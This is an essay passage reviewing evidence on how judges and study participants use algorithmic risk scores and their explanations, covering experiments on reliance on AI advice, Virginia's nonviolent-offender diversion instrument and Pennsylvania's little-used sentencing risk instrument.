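Race had no significant relationship with these departures once Green and Chen accounted for other facts. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more earlier arrests and convictions, and Black defendants had more of these on average. The score had already counted this record, so participants were counting it twice. A list of the score's inputs is supposed to prevent this, but Green and Chen did not test whether such a list would help.

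### Judges sentencing a richer and a poorer defendant

In a 2020 sentencing experiment by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan, 340 judges each read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree, and the file either did or didn't include risk assessment information. The table gives the probability of jail or prison, as reported in Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*.

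| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The same risk information made judges harsher towards the poorer man and more lenient towards the richer one. The researchers suggest that judges treated poverty as a partial excuse unless they saw the risk information, which led them to treat it as a sign of future crime.

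The two effects almost exactly cancel out. If judges saw equal numbers of each defendant, the overall incarceration rate would be about 53% with or without the risk information. The information reversed which defendant was more likely to be locked up, but someone who looked only at the overall rate would see no effect.

The experiment probably overstates the effect in court, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose a borderline case in which either probation or incarceration was plausible, and judges in court have fuller files and meet the people involved. Only about 85 judges saw each version, and all of them considered the same offence at a moderate-to-high level of risk. The case also had no correct sentence, so the results cannot show whether judges would notice a wrong score.

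### Testing the *Loomis* warnings

Wisconsin's written cautions about COMPAS are a very general kind of explanation, covering the instrument's limits but not the defendant's own score. In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested these cautions on 878 lay participants with jury experience. They used 50 past cases with known outcomes and asked about bail.

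According to Max Planck Law's summary under the same title, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying who would reoffend. Putting the warnings into plain language and adding that the predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

Participants did follow the advice less often when they got a combination of feedback, payment for accuracy and strong graphical warnings. Unfortunately, this happened mostly when the advice was closer to the truth, which is roughly what one would expect from a warning that is the same for every defendant.

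### Why understanding a score is different from catching its errors

Suppose the report on the 26-year-old lists 4 points for his convictions and 3 for his probation. A judge who reads this understands how the score came to 7, and she may trust the instrument more because both factors seem sensible. But she has no reason to suspect that the officer entered the same conviction twice, since the explanation would be identical for a man with two real convictions. A researcher who tested only her understanding or trust would conclude that the explanation had worked.

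People's opinion of an explanation is also not a reliable guide to whether it helps them notice errors. In an experiment on checking factual claims, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants rated explained answers as more helpful than unexplained ones. They also reported using the explanations almost as often when the system was wrong (48.1%) as when it was right (55.5%).

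Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, directly measured whether people rejected wrong advice. They had 240 people assess used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some also got a written explanation, which made them more inclined to follow the advice whether or not it was right. Even so, participants' decisions became more accurate overall, presumably because most of the advice was right.

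Explanations can make people's decisions more accurate overall without helping them catch wrong advice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions and the advice is right in 75 of them. Without explanations, they follow 70% of the right advice and reject 40% of the wrong advice, which gives 52.5 + 10 = 62.5 correct decisions. With explanations, they follow 80% of the right advice and reject 38% of the wrong advice, which gives 60 + 9.5 = 69.5 correct decisions, although they catch slightly fewer errors. A court might reasonably welcome this improvement, but it would not help a defendant whose score is wrong.

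Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the system's separate conclusions from the car's photographs and from its specifications. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more often, even though it was no more likely to be right. Disagreement did not change their decisions. Courts could have a similar problem. The bars for general and violent reoffending in Loomis's report were both high, and a judge might see the second as confirming the first, even though both drew heavily on the same criminal record.

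Text explanations can be especially persuasive to people with little experience of AI. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) recorded participants' answers before and after they saw the AI's advice. Among people new to AI who got text explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and they had been wrong, but 73.3% also switched when the AI was wrong and they had been right. The explanations therefore barely helped them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

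Some of the evidence is positive. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the effect of explanations varied by task. In one task, people given explanations agreed most often with correct predictions and recovered most often from wrong ones. In another, people recovered from errors least often with written explanations and most often when they saw the predicted probabilities, though those differences weren't statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues review an earlier experiment in which explanations that contradicted themselves reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved performance but adding explanations didn't improve it further.

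These results make more sense if an explanation's value depends on whether people can check it against something else. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's ability to independently verify a claim predicted reliance better than whether they were given an explanation. By that standard, a list of convictions is a much better explanation if it includes case numbers. Few of the experiments tested anything like such a list, so they are weaker evidence against it than against a persuasive paragraph about why someone is high-risk.

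### Explanations in reoffending cases

Recent experiments that use reoffending data provide little evidence on whether explanations help people notice a wrong score. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) had an AI model write risk scores from 1 to 10 for defendants in the COMPAS data, with reasons in different tones. After reading the advice, participants changed their own scores by more than a point on average. But the study used only cases in which the AI's risk label matched the COMPAS label, so participants saw no labels that were wrong by the study's own standard. The study therefore could not measure whether they would reject a wrong label.

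Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, studied a different kind of explanation that warned of possible ethnic bias in the system. They asked 48 non-experts to grant or deny parole to people with profiles derived from the COMPAS data. Each participant made decisions alone, with a recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the system's supposed bias. Participants' decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias with the charts than when they decided alone.

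Only the comparison between explained and unexplained recommendations isolates the effect of the charts, and the gain in fairness there was marginal. The bias figures came from a random number generator, not a real model. The experiment therefore suggests that a reminder about bias can change how people decide, but it can't show that they learned to spot a biased recommendation.

The measure of accuracy has a further problem. To balance the data, Daish and colleagues copied each criminal history onto invented people of different races, sexes and ages, and kept the original person's outcome. In their example, a 24-year-old man and a 54-year-old woman with the same history therefore have the same "correct" answer. A participant who sensibly rated the woman as lower risk because of her age would get no credit.

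Changing when people see the advice may be more promising than explaining it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the user, and people made better decisions with it than with constant advice. A court could hardly adopt this directly, because if a judge saw scores for only some defendants, both sides would want to know why, and the judge might read meaning into a missing score.

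### From online participants to a courtroom

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, lists crowd-workers, who do short online tasks for pay, as the participants in nearly all the studies it covers. Judges may well behave differently. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring, found that online workers over-relied on wrong AI suggestions more than tutors did. Judges could have a similar advantage over lay participants, but they can't check a risk score against what a defendant will later do, the way a tutor can check feedback for errors.

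Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that using lay people makes it easier to attribute a result to the advice alone, because judges come from courts with different customs and differ in their experience of risk scores. However, their experiment can show only how a prediction affects people in general, not how it affects a judge with long experience of sentencing.

The materials are unrealistic as well. Participants saw the same few relevant facts about each defendant, in the same order, and had no documents that could reveal an error in the score. Judges get police reports, victim statements and clinical assessments, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that such material makes real decisions much noisier than laboratory ones. This material could distract a judge from an error in the score or help the judge find it.

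The participants also worked alone and quickly. The 50 predictions in the first experiment took about 25 minutes, and the median participant in Green and Chen's experiment finished 25 predictions in 12 minutes. In a contested sentencing, the defence lawyer and the prosecutor each have a reason to look for mistakes in the score, and the defendant usually knows how many convictions he has. An explanation that doesn't help a hurried reader might still help a lawyer who goes over it with her client. The experiments did not test this use of explanations, which may be the most important one.

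Finally, the decisions had no real consequences. Green and Chen paid participants a bonus of up to $2 for accurate predictions, but the participants did not have to face a victim, an appeal or an election. Real consequences could lead a judge to check the score more carefully because someone's liberty is at stake, or to follow a high score to avoid blame if the person reoffends.

### A field experiment in college admissions

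*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these limits. It studied admissions officers making real decisions on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. The officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to 73% of applicants. They chose at random which model's score to display, which let them test the effect of a better or worse score without knowingly using an inferior model on anyone. They did not tell the officers that a second score existed or show them how uncertain the displayed score was.

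Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of those shown with the better score and 4.0% of those shown with the worse one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. However, because only about 4% of applicants get in, the results are still compatible with a better score raising an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

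The experiment is somewhat reassuring about presentence reports that give a score without recommending an action, because experienced professionals with a full file apparently don't necessarily follow the score. The result applies less well to scores that come with a cut-off and a recommendation, because the university used its scores only to help officers direct their attention. The two models' scores also differed by only about 1.5 points on average, whereas a single wrong entry can move a defendant into another risk band.

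The study can't show whether the officers were good at noticing wrong scores, because an admissions decision has no correct answer to check a score against. The officers may have given the scores little attention, in which case a court would gain little by introducing one. They may instead have used the scores but sensibly ignored small differences, and judges who did the same might still be swayed by an error large enough to matter.

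## Virginia's sentencing courts: a recommendation that judges may decline

Virginia's judges get a recommendation, unlike the admissions officers in that field experiment, who saw a score without one. For nonviolent offenders with low scores, the sentencing papers recommend an alternative to the prison or jail term in the state's guidelines. Judges may decline it without giving a reason, and they do so about half the time. All of the state's felony courts have used this system since 2002, so researchers have enough sentences to estimate what the recommendation changes and how judges use their power to decline it.

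### Who gets a risk score

In 1994 Virginia's legislature voted to abolish parole and to lengthen sentences for violent crime, in some cases to six times what similar offenders had been serving. To keep the cost from overwhelming the prison system, it had the new sentencing commission find the lowest-risk 25% of drug and property offenders heading for incarceration and divert them to other sanctions (Garrett and Monahan, *Judging Risk*, 2018). The aim was to free prison beds without much extra crime.

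The commission tested its first instrument in pilot courts from 1997 and extended it to all felony larceny, fraud and drug cases in July 2002. That version used employment and marital status along with age, gender and criminal record. After a new study of reoffending, the commission replaced it with two forms, one for drug offences and one for larceny and fraud, neither of which uses employment or marital status. The agenda for the commission's September meeting included a new assessment for larceny and fraud, so that form may change again (Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission, 2025).

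A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the form, but only if the ordinary guidelines recommend jail or prison. People are ineligible if they have a current or earlier violent felony conviction, distributed an ounce or more of cocaine, or face a mandatory minimum term. According to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), only 40% of nonviolent offenders were eligible in fiscal 2025 (July 2024 to June 2025).

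### One defendant on the larceny form

Suppose a 41-year-old man pleads guilty to felony larceny. He has one earlier felony conviction, for which he spent time in jail, and he was not on probation when he committed the theft. Suppose also that the guidelines recommend one to two years in prison. He is eligible because larceny is a covered offence, he faces incarceration, and none of the exclusions applies.

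The officer enters the five facts from the opening section, which range from the defendant's age to whether he was under legal restraint. For a drug offence, the officer would also answer a question about the defendant's juvenile record, and a question about any arrest or confinement in the past twelve months would replace the one on legal restraint. The officer then adds up the points for these answers. A total below the cut-off produces a recommendation for an alternative sanction, and a total above it leaves the guidelines range unchanged. The forms are public, so the defendant's lawyer can check the arithmetic, which Loomis's lawyer could not do with COMPAS.

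Assume that his total falls below the cut-off. The table shows how the commission would treat four possible sentences.

| Sentence | How the commission counts it | Written reason required? |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | Agreement, through diversion | No |
| Six months in a local jail | Agreement, through diversion | No |
| Eighteen months in prison | Agreement, within the ordinary range | No |
| Three years in prison | Departure, harsher than recommended | Yes |

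The third row is important because the judge has completely rejected the recommendation, yet the state records the sentence as agreeing with the guidelines.

### When a judge must give reasons

Section 19.2-298.01 of the Code of Virginia requires the court to review the worksheets for the discretionary sentencing guidelines and consider whether the guidelines are suitable. A judge who sentences outside the guidelines must give a written reason. The ordinary range remains available for people with low risk scores, so a judge who declines diversion and sentences within that range has not departed from the guidelines and need not explain the decision. Garrett and Monahan confirm that Virginia does not treat ignoring the risk assessment as a departure.

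If the same man had scored above the cut-off, probation would have been a departure from the guidelines and required a written reason. Judges therefore have to do more to spare a high scorer prison than to imprison a low scorer, which is odd for a reform meant to reduce imprisonment. Since July 2021, however, the bottom of a range that starts at three years or less drops to zero if the judge finds that the defendant accepted responsibility, expressed remorse or gave substantial assistance. With that finding, the larceny defendant could get probation within the guidelines whatever his score. Judges made such a finding in 17.8% of all guidelines cases in fiscal 2025.

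Even the duty to explain departures has little force. Under subsection F of § 19.2-298.01, in FindLaw's text, a failure to follow the section is not reviewable on appeal. In fiscal 2025 the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission could not identify a reason for 337 of 1,677 lenient departures or for 284 of 1,924 harsh ones. When judges do give reasons, the public data do not preserve their words. The notes to the commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data* explain that staff sort the reasons into categories, up to three per case.

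The 2025 statute on human involvement in algorithmic decisions adds nothing here, since a judge who declines a recommendation is plainly involved.

### How many people judges divert

Garrett and Monahan analysed the commission's data for fiscal 2016, which can be set beside the newest figures.

| | Fiscal 2016 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible people with a completed form | 7,416 | 4,225 |
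| Share with a recommendation for an alternative | 46% | 49% |
| Share of those who received one | 42.2% | 49.3% |
| People diverted as recommended, as a share of all with a form | 19% | 24% |
| Share of those diverted who went to jail instead of prison | 47% | 33% |

Judges followed a larger share of the recommendations in 2025 than in 2016, but they diverted fewer people (about 1,020, compared with 1,433) because far fewer people had a completed form. The counts are not strictly comparable because the 2025 figures leave out cases in which the court deferred its finding, and the form was missing for another 1,027 eligible people in 2016.

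Virginia counts a jail term of under a year as diversion from prison. Of every 100 people recommended for diversion in fiscal 2025, judges diverted about 49, but about 16 of those went to jail. At most a third of the people recommended for diversion therefore avoided a new term in jail or prison.

The commission reports that sentences agreed with the guidelines in 88.4% of eligible cases, but this figure does not measure how often judges followed the risk assessment. It combines the 24.3% of cases in which judges used the recommended alternative with the 64.1% in which they sentenced within the ordinary range. The second group includes both people with high scores and people whose diversion the judge declined. Judges overrode about 51% of the recommendations for an alternative.

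The reform has come close to its original goal of diverting a quarter of eligible people. The instrument now recommends diversion for about half of them, and judges agree in about half of those cases, so 24% are recommended for diversion and receive it. But these people are not necessarily the quarter with the lowest risk, and many of them might have received the same sentence without any instrument. In fiscal 2016, judges also gave alternative sentences to 23.4% of people who scored above the cut-off.

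Low scorers have lighter records, so judges would have treated them more leniently even without a recommendation. The recommendation therefore doesn't explain the whole difference of about 19 percentage points between that 23.4% and the 42.2% diversion rate for low scorers.

### Comparing people on either side of the cut-off

Regression discontinuity avoids this problem by comparing people just either side of a cut-off. Someone one point below it and someone one point above it should be much alike, but only the first gets a recommendation for diversion. Researchers estimate how sentences change with the score on each side, then measure the jump at the cut-off:

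$$\text{jump}=\lim_{s\downarrow c}E[Y\mid S=s]-\lim_{s\uparrow c}E[Y\mid S=s]$$

Here $S$ is the score, $c$ is the cut-off and $Y$ is an outcome such as months of incarceration. The first term is the average outcome as scores approach the cut-off from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below. For example, sentences might rise by half a month with each extra point, but by two and a half months at the cut-off. The extra two months would be the effect of losing the recommendation.

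The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off. Its results would be misleading if officers adjusted their answers to get people they favoured under the cut-off, because those just below it would then differ in other ways from those just above. It also measures the effect only for people near the cut-off, who may be the hardest for judges to decide about.

Stevenson and Doleac applied this method to sentences from the first two years of statewide use. In their 2019 draft, people just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. In the 2023 appendix to the published article, the difference in length is 1.75 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months. The 95% confidence interval runs from about five days to more than three months. The recommendation seems to have had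 an effect, but it did not change most decisions. Fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion received it.

### Why incarceration and reoffending did not fall

The jump at the cut-off shows that judges responded to the recommendation, but it can't show whether the instrument reduced incarceration overall. To estimate the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible people with people convicted of felonies that the assessment did not cover, before and after July 2002. For example, if incarceration had fallen by 3 percentage points in the first group and 1 in the second, they would have attributed the 2-point difference to the instrument. This method assumes that incarceration would have followed the same trend in both groups without the instrument.

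The comparison covers about 64,600 defendants. The appendix gives these estimates for eligible people, with intervals calculated from its standard errors.

| Outcome | Level before adoption | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | 79.1% | +1.0 percentage point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Average sentence | 9.3 months | +0.2 months | −0.2 to +0.6 |
| New felony conviction within three years | 19.2% | +0.8 percentage points | −0.2 to +1.8 |

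None of these changes is clearly different from zero, and all three are in the opposite direction from what a diversion programme intends. With six or eight years of data instead of four, the estimated rise in reoffending is about one percentage point and just reaches statistical significance. This is weak evidence that the instrument increased crime, but it makes a substantial reduction unlikely. The published article concludes that the assessment produced no detectable gains in public safety or reductions in incarceration.

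The two sets of results fit together if judges became more lenient towards low scorers and harsher towards high scorers. Suppose judges used to incarcerate 38 of 50 low scorers and 42 of 50 high scorers, and now incarcerate 36 and 44. The score has changed some sentences, but the total is still 80. The draft finds roughly this pattern. One judge told Garrett and Monahan that he or she supported the assessment because it served only to reduce recommended incarceration. The form does indeed never recommend a longer term, but a judge who sees that a defendant was not recommended for diversion still learns something unfavourable about him.

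Moving prison and jail terms from low scorers to high scorers should prevent some crime. Stevenson and Doleac considered three reasons why they couldn't find this effect. One was that incarceration might make high-risk people more likely to reoffend later. They tested this using the jump in incarceration at the cut-off as a source of near-random variation in who was locked up, and found that incarceration instead reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

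Another reason was that the instrument might predict poorly. It ranked people by risk only slightly better than chance, with the AUC of 0.579 reported in the opening section. Even the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. With such weak prediction, moving jail terms from low scorers to high scorers could prevent few convictions. To use invented numbers, if judges move 3 jail terms per 100 defendants in this way, and high scorers are 10 percentage points more likely to get a new conviction, the change prevents about 0.3 convictions per 100 defendants. An effect that small would be hard to detect in these data.

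The remaining explanation was that judges were pursuing aims other than preventing reoffending, particularly when they sentenced young people.

Judges also seem to have used the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac take this to mean that judges did not find them useful, though judges may instead have returned to old habits. The higher diversion rate in 2025 doesn't show that the score has regained its influence, because judges may have become more lenient towards nonviolent offenders for other reasons. Nobody has repeated the comparison at the cut-off with the current forms and recent sentences.

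Virginia's separate assessment for sexual offences can only raise the top of the recommended range. People just above its cut-off got sentences about 34% longer than people just below it, yet sentences for sexual offences fell on average after the state adopted the assessment. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient, since several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Judges still rarely use the raised part of the range. In fiscal 2025 they sentenced within it in 8 of the 133 cases where the score allowed it.

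### Leniency towards the young

Because youth raises the risk score, defendants under 23 would have received much harsher sentences than before if judges had always followed the instrument. In the draft's simulation of full compliance, their chance of incarceration rises by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences by 53%. The actual increases were 4 points and 12%, so judges prevented most of the increase by using their discretion.

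The appendix shows the same tendency case by case. Young defendants got sentences about 23% shorter than older ones with the same risk score, guidelines recommendation and judge. The gap seems to reflect deliberate mercy, but part of it could come from how the score counts age. A 20-year-old gets points for his age, so he can reach the same total as a 40-year-old despite having a lighter record. A judge who ignored age and looked only at the record would appear to favour the young. Controlling for the guidelines recommendation, which reflects much of the record, probably removes only some of this effect.

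The effect of full compliance in the rest of the state depends on how compliance is defined. If everyone with a low score had avoided custody, incarceration among eligible people would have fallen by about 19 percentage points. If judges had instead given a twelve-month jail term to those low scorers who faced prison, it would have fallen by about 7 points. When the simulation also gave each high scorer the average sentence for people with the same score and guidelines recommendation, incarceration rose by about 5 points. This rise is probably an artefact, because an average that includes even one jail term is above zero, so nearly every high scorer is incarcerated in the simulation. The published article concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

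### Race and the use of discretion

The instrument did not use race, but Black defendants had substantially higher scores on average. Statewide, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that its adoption widened the racial gap in sentencing, but they can't rule out a moderate increase. With six years of data, they estimate that sentences for Black defendants grew by about 6% relative to those for other defendants, with an interval from a 2% fall to a 15% rise.

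The racial gap did widen among the judges who responded most to the recommendation. One reason was that Black defendants had higher scores, so fewer of them benefited from a low one. The other was that judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Statewide, Black defendants got sentences about 13% longer than other defendants with the same score, guidelines recommendation and judge, even after the researchers controlled for a second risk estimate that included race.

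That figure doesn't prove that race caused the difference, since judges knew things about each case that aren't in the data. But it comes from the same analysis as the leniency towards the young, so anyone who credits judges with correcting the instrument's treatment of youth has to account for it too. Full compliance would not clearly have helped Black defendants, though, as the simulations suggest that it might have slightly increased racial disparities.

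### What judges thought of the assessment

Between November 2017 and January 2018, Garrett and Monahan surveyed all 161 of Virginia's circuit judges, who handle felony cases, and 85 replied. About eight in ten said that sentences for drug and property offences should take account of the risk of reoffending as well as the seriousness of the crime. About eight in ten also said they were familiar with the assessment.

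Fewer judges used the assessment consistently. Around half said they always or almost always considered the result, and another third said they usually did. When asked how they judged the risk of a new crime, about half said they relied equally on the assessment and their own experience, while a third relied mainly on experience. One judge paid "very little attention" to the worksheets and compared using them to going to psychics.

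These answers may overstate how much judges use the risk assessment and know about it. Judges who cared about it were perhaps more likely to reply, and it is easy to say that one "considers" a score, as *Loomis* showed. The survey also asked judges whether they felt familiar with the assessment but did not test what they knew. New judges saw two slides about it in a 26-slide presentation and got no further instruction on it. A judge could be familiar with the form and still not know, for instance, that 19% of low-scoring larceny and fraud offenders in the commission's research had a new felony conviction within three years, compared with 38% of those with higher scores.

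The judges' main practical complaint was the supply of alternatives. Seven in ten called the programmes in their area less than adequate, and another 5% called them virtually non-existent. Three-quarters said more programmes would change how they sentenced. One reported a thirteen-week wait for a first interview with the local mental health service.

This shortage can explain some refusals, because a judge can't send someone to a treatment programme that does not exist, but it probably can't explain most of them. In fiscal 2025, 28% of the people diverted as recommended received substance abuse treatment as part of the sentence, while about half were placed on supervised probation. Judges could often have followed the recommendation without a treatment place.

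Judges also varied widely in how often they diverted low scorers in fiscal 2016, from 7% for one judge to 85% for another. Some of that variation is chance, since the average judge saw only about 21 such people that year. But the 31 judicial circuits averaged about 110 each, too many for chance to explain the range from 22% to 67% between circuits. Local programmes and different kinds of cases presumably explain part of it. Still, two defendants with the same low score could have very different odds of diversion depending on where they committed the offence.

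Prosecutors also influence these decisions. About 90% of Virginia's guidelines cases with a recorded method of conviction end in guilty pleas, and a plea agreement is among the most common reasons judges give for both lenient and harsh departures. Of the fiscal 2016 cases with no completed risk form, 62% had a written plea agreement, compared with 39% of those with a completed form. Lawyers may sometimes have agreed on the sentence before anyone calculated a score, so the data may record a judge as declining a recommendation when the judge was accepting a plea agreement.

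### Did judges correct the instrument or defeat the reform?

Stevenson and Doleac's findings can be read as favourable to judicial discretion. The instrument counted youth only as a risk factor. Judges knew that it was also a reason for leniency, one the law has long recognised, and they departed from the scores in that direction consistently. An advisory recommendation is supposed to allow such departures, and a binding one would have sent many more people under 23 to jail or prison.

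On the less favourable reading, the legislature asked for fewer nonviolent people in prison, the commission built an instrument to select which ones to keep out, and judges declined to cooperate. They rejected more than half of the recommendations and paid less attention to the scores over time, and total incarceration did not change.

The two readings mostly concern different defendants. Leniency towards the young explains why some people with high scores got light sentences. It doesn't explain why judges imprisoned people with low scores, few of whom are likely to be young, since youth raises a score. The larceny defendant in the worked example is 41, so his youth couldn't explain a decision to give him eighteen months in prison despite the recommendation. The first reading is a good defence of the lenient overrides, but the reform failed largely because judges refused to spare low-scoring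 defendants prison.

Some of those refusals may have been right. The judge might know that the defendant stole from an elderly neighbour who trusted him, or that he had already failed on probation twice, and the larceny form covers neither. Such a weak predictor also gives judges little reason to set aside their own firm view of a case. But nobody can tell how many refusals were justified, because judges did not have to explain them.

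Garrett and Monahan asked judges about requiring a written reason for declining an alternative. Six in ten thought the requirement would lead to more diversion, but two-thirds opposed it. One objected that it would take 3 to 10 minutes per sentencing and slow down the courts. At the fiscal 2025 rate of about 1,050 refusals a year, that comes to between 50 and 175 hours a year statewide, or at most about an hour for each of 161 judges.

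## Pennsylvania: a sentencing instrument that judges ignored

Virginia's judges receive recommendations about the sentence itself, and they decline about half of those for diversion. Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument produces only a recommendation that the judge get a fuller report on some defendants before deciding. The state's sentencing commission worked on the instrument for most of a decade and, as critics objected, removed much of what judges would have seen. Dasha Pruss, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, asked judges how they used the result, and nearly all of them told her that they did not use it.

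### From the 2010 mandate to the 2020 launch

In 2010 Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to adopt a risk assessment instrument to help judges determine the appropriate sentence. The law left open whether judges would use it to evaluate someone's risk of reoffending, to decide whether the court needed a more thorough assessment, or to find candidates for alternative sentences. The commission chose the second use, hoping it would lead to the third.

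The state's sentencing commission published five drafts of the instrument between April 2015 and July 2019, and held at least three public hearings on each. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) counts more than 100 testimonies from 2017 to 2019 and describes them as overwhelmingly negative. Civil liberties and community groups feared that the instrument would reproduce racial bias, and probation officers objected to the extra work. Commission staff told Pruss that the law required them to go ahead anyway.

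The commission tried to meet the objections, as the AI Now Institute (2019), one of the critics, acknowledged. For example, the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed 7th Edition Sentencing Guidelines, Amendment 4; Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2017) used arrests in its scales, while the final version counts a new arrest only if it leads to a conviction. The commission also changed what the judge would see.

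| Version | What the judge would see |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | A summary of the person's risk compared with people convicted of similarly serious offences, including the risk band and accuracy rates |
| November 2018 | A summary of the factors behind the score, reoffending rates for each score, the risk band and accuracy |
| July 2019 | "RNR Report Recommended" for low-risk and high-risk people, with no band |
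| In use since July 2020 | "Additional Information" for low-risk and high-risk people, "NA" for everyone else |

(An RNR report covers a person's risk, the problems that contribute to it, such as addiction, and the treatment likely to suit them.)

The April 2018 draft of the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* would have required judges to consider the summary and announce the risk band in open court. It recommended only a fuller report, not a particular sentence, and judges were not to treat the score as an aggravating or mitigating factor. After the revisions, the commission still recommended a report, but judges could no longer see why.

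In September 2019 the Pennsylvania Bulletin (2019) published the adopted instrument. That month legislators introduced the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1799* (2019), which would have repealed the mandate. Courts began using the instrument, at least officially, on 1 July 2020.

### The scale behind the notation

The score runs from 0 to 18 and has seven items: age, gender, number of earlier convictions, the types of those earlier offences, the type of the current offence, whether there are multiple current convictions, and any juvenile record that counts under the guidelines. Software takes these from court and commission records, so nobody has to interview the defendant. People under 21 get 5 points for age and people over 49 get none. Being male adds 1 point.

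The Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* set three risk bands. A score below 5 points is low risk (about 18% of people), 5 to 11 is typical risk (78%), and 12 or more is high risk (4%). The instrument doesn't apply when drink-driving is the most serious offence.

Someone under 21 therefore gets too many points from age alone to fall in the low band. A 20-year-old man with no record will usually get "NA", although he might be someone a judge would consider for an alternative sentence. By contrast, Pennsylvania's ordinary rules require a judge who does without a presentence report to give a reason if the defendant is under 21 or a first-time offender.

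The notation is also a poor guide to whether a person's risk is unusually low or unusually high. About 22 of every 100 people get it, 18 of them low-risk and 4 high-risk. A judge who saw only "Additional Information" should guess that the person is low-risk, and would be right about four times in five. But one judge told Pruss that the label might raise concern about how dangerous the defendant was, because people know it comes from "the risk tool". Judges also know the defendant's age and record, which should often correct this impression.

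In 2019 a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the November 2018 draft of the instrument, whose high-risk band started at a score of 10. They found that 48% of the people classified as high-risk did not reoffend, while 16% of the low-risk group did. They recommended using only the low-risk predictions. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing replied in its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019) that one should also consider how many of the people who reoffended had been classified as high-risk, which was 77%. That figure supports the instrument less than it appears to, because the commission's table has only low-risk and high-risk rows. It can't show how the instrument performs when most people fall into a third, typical band.

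The commission kept both bands but raised the high cut-off to 12, which the students had also suggested. It rejected their advice to drop gender, because fewer women would then have counted as low-risk and more as high-risk.

### What judges told Pruss

Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Philadelphia, Allegheny, Delaware, Dauphin and York counties. She had approached 86, so the response rate was 17%. She also spoke to probation officers and to current and former commission staff. She gives the total as 23 people, though the groups she lists add up to 22.

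Only two of the judges regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember a case where it had affected their decision to order a presentence report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". Several asked Pruss to show them where the notation was on the guideline form. One did not believe that the county had such an instrument and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. All but two had some misconception about it, such as that it showed them risk scores.

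The judges' distrust of statistics explains some of this. About half worried that the instrument didn't account for the defendant's humanity, and several thought it was inferior to an experienced judge. But Pruss argues that algorithm aversion is too simple an explanation. Most of the judges supported risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case, and many wanted more data at sentencing. Of the four who promoted other risk instruments, only one regularly consulted this one. Judges also tended to give practical reasons for ignoring the instrument first, and to raise doubts about prediction late in the interview, when Pruss asked about concerns.

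Her own explanation has three parts, all about how the courts and the commission work. One is county habit. Some judges ordered presentence reports in every trial case, some only in serious ones, and some almost never, and none of them wanted to change. Nearly half didn't find the reports helpful. In Philadelphia and Allegheny, the two most populous counties, the reports mostly repeated what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. Getting one could take 60 days or longer, and one judge refused to let a defendant "sit 8 more weeks in jail because some computer program said so".

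That judge had a point, because low-risk people often face short sentences, and someone waiting in jail for a report could lose more time than the report would save. The commission also estimated that it would recommend reports in about 9,750 cases a year, but it provided no extra money for them. A probation officer told Pruss that the department had feared a flood of requests and was relieved when it didn't come.

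The revisions had also left judges with a notation that most found unhelpful. Over half wanted different information. One asked to see the maths behind the assessment, and another would have preferred the labels "high, moderate, or low", which the commission had removed.

The third reason judges ignored the instrument is poor communication. The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards* provided for six months of training for judges and practitioners from January 2020, but the pandemic disrupted it. Pruss suspects the problem is more general, since one judge was attending an online training session in the background during their interview.

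### Why ignoring the notation is different from overruling it

A judge who overrules a recommendation has seen it and decided that something else matters more. Most of the judges in Pruss's study simply ignored the recommendations. The difference is easy to miss in court data, because a judge who ignores every recommendation can still appear to follow them.

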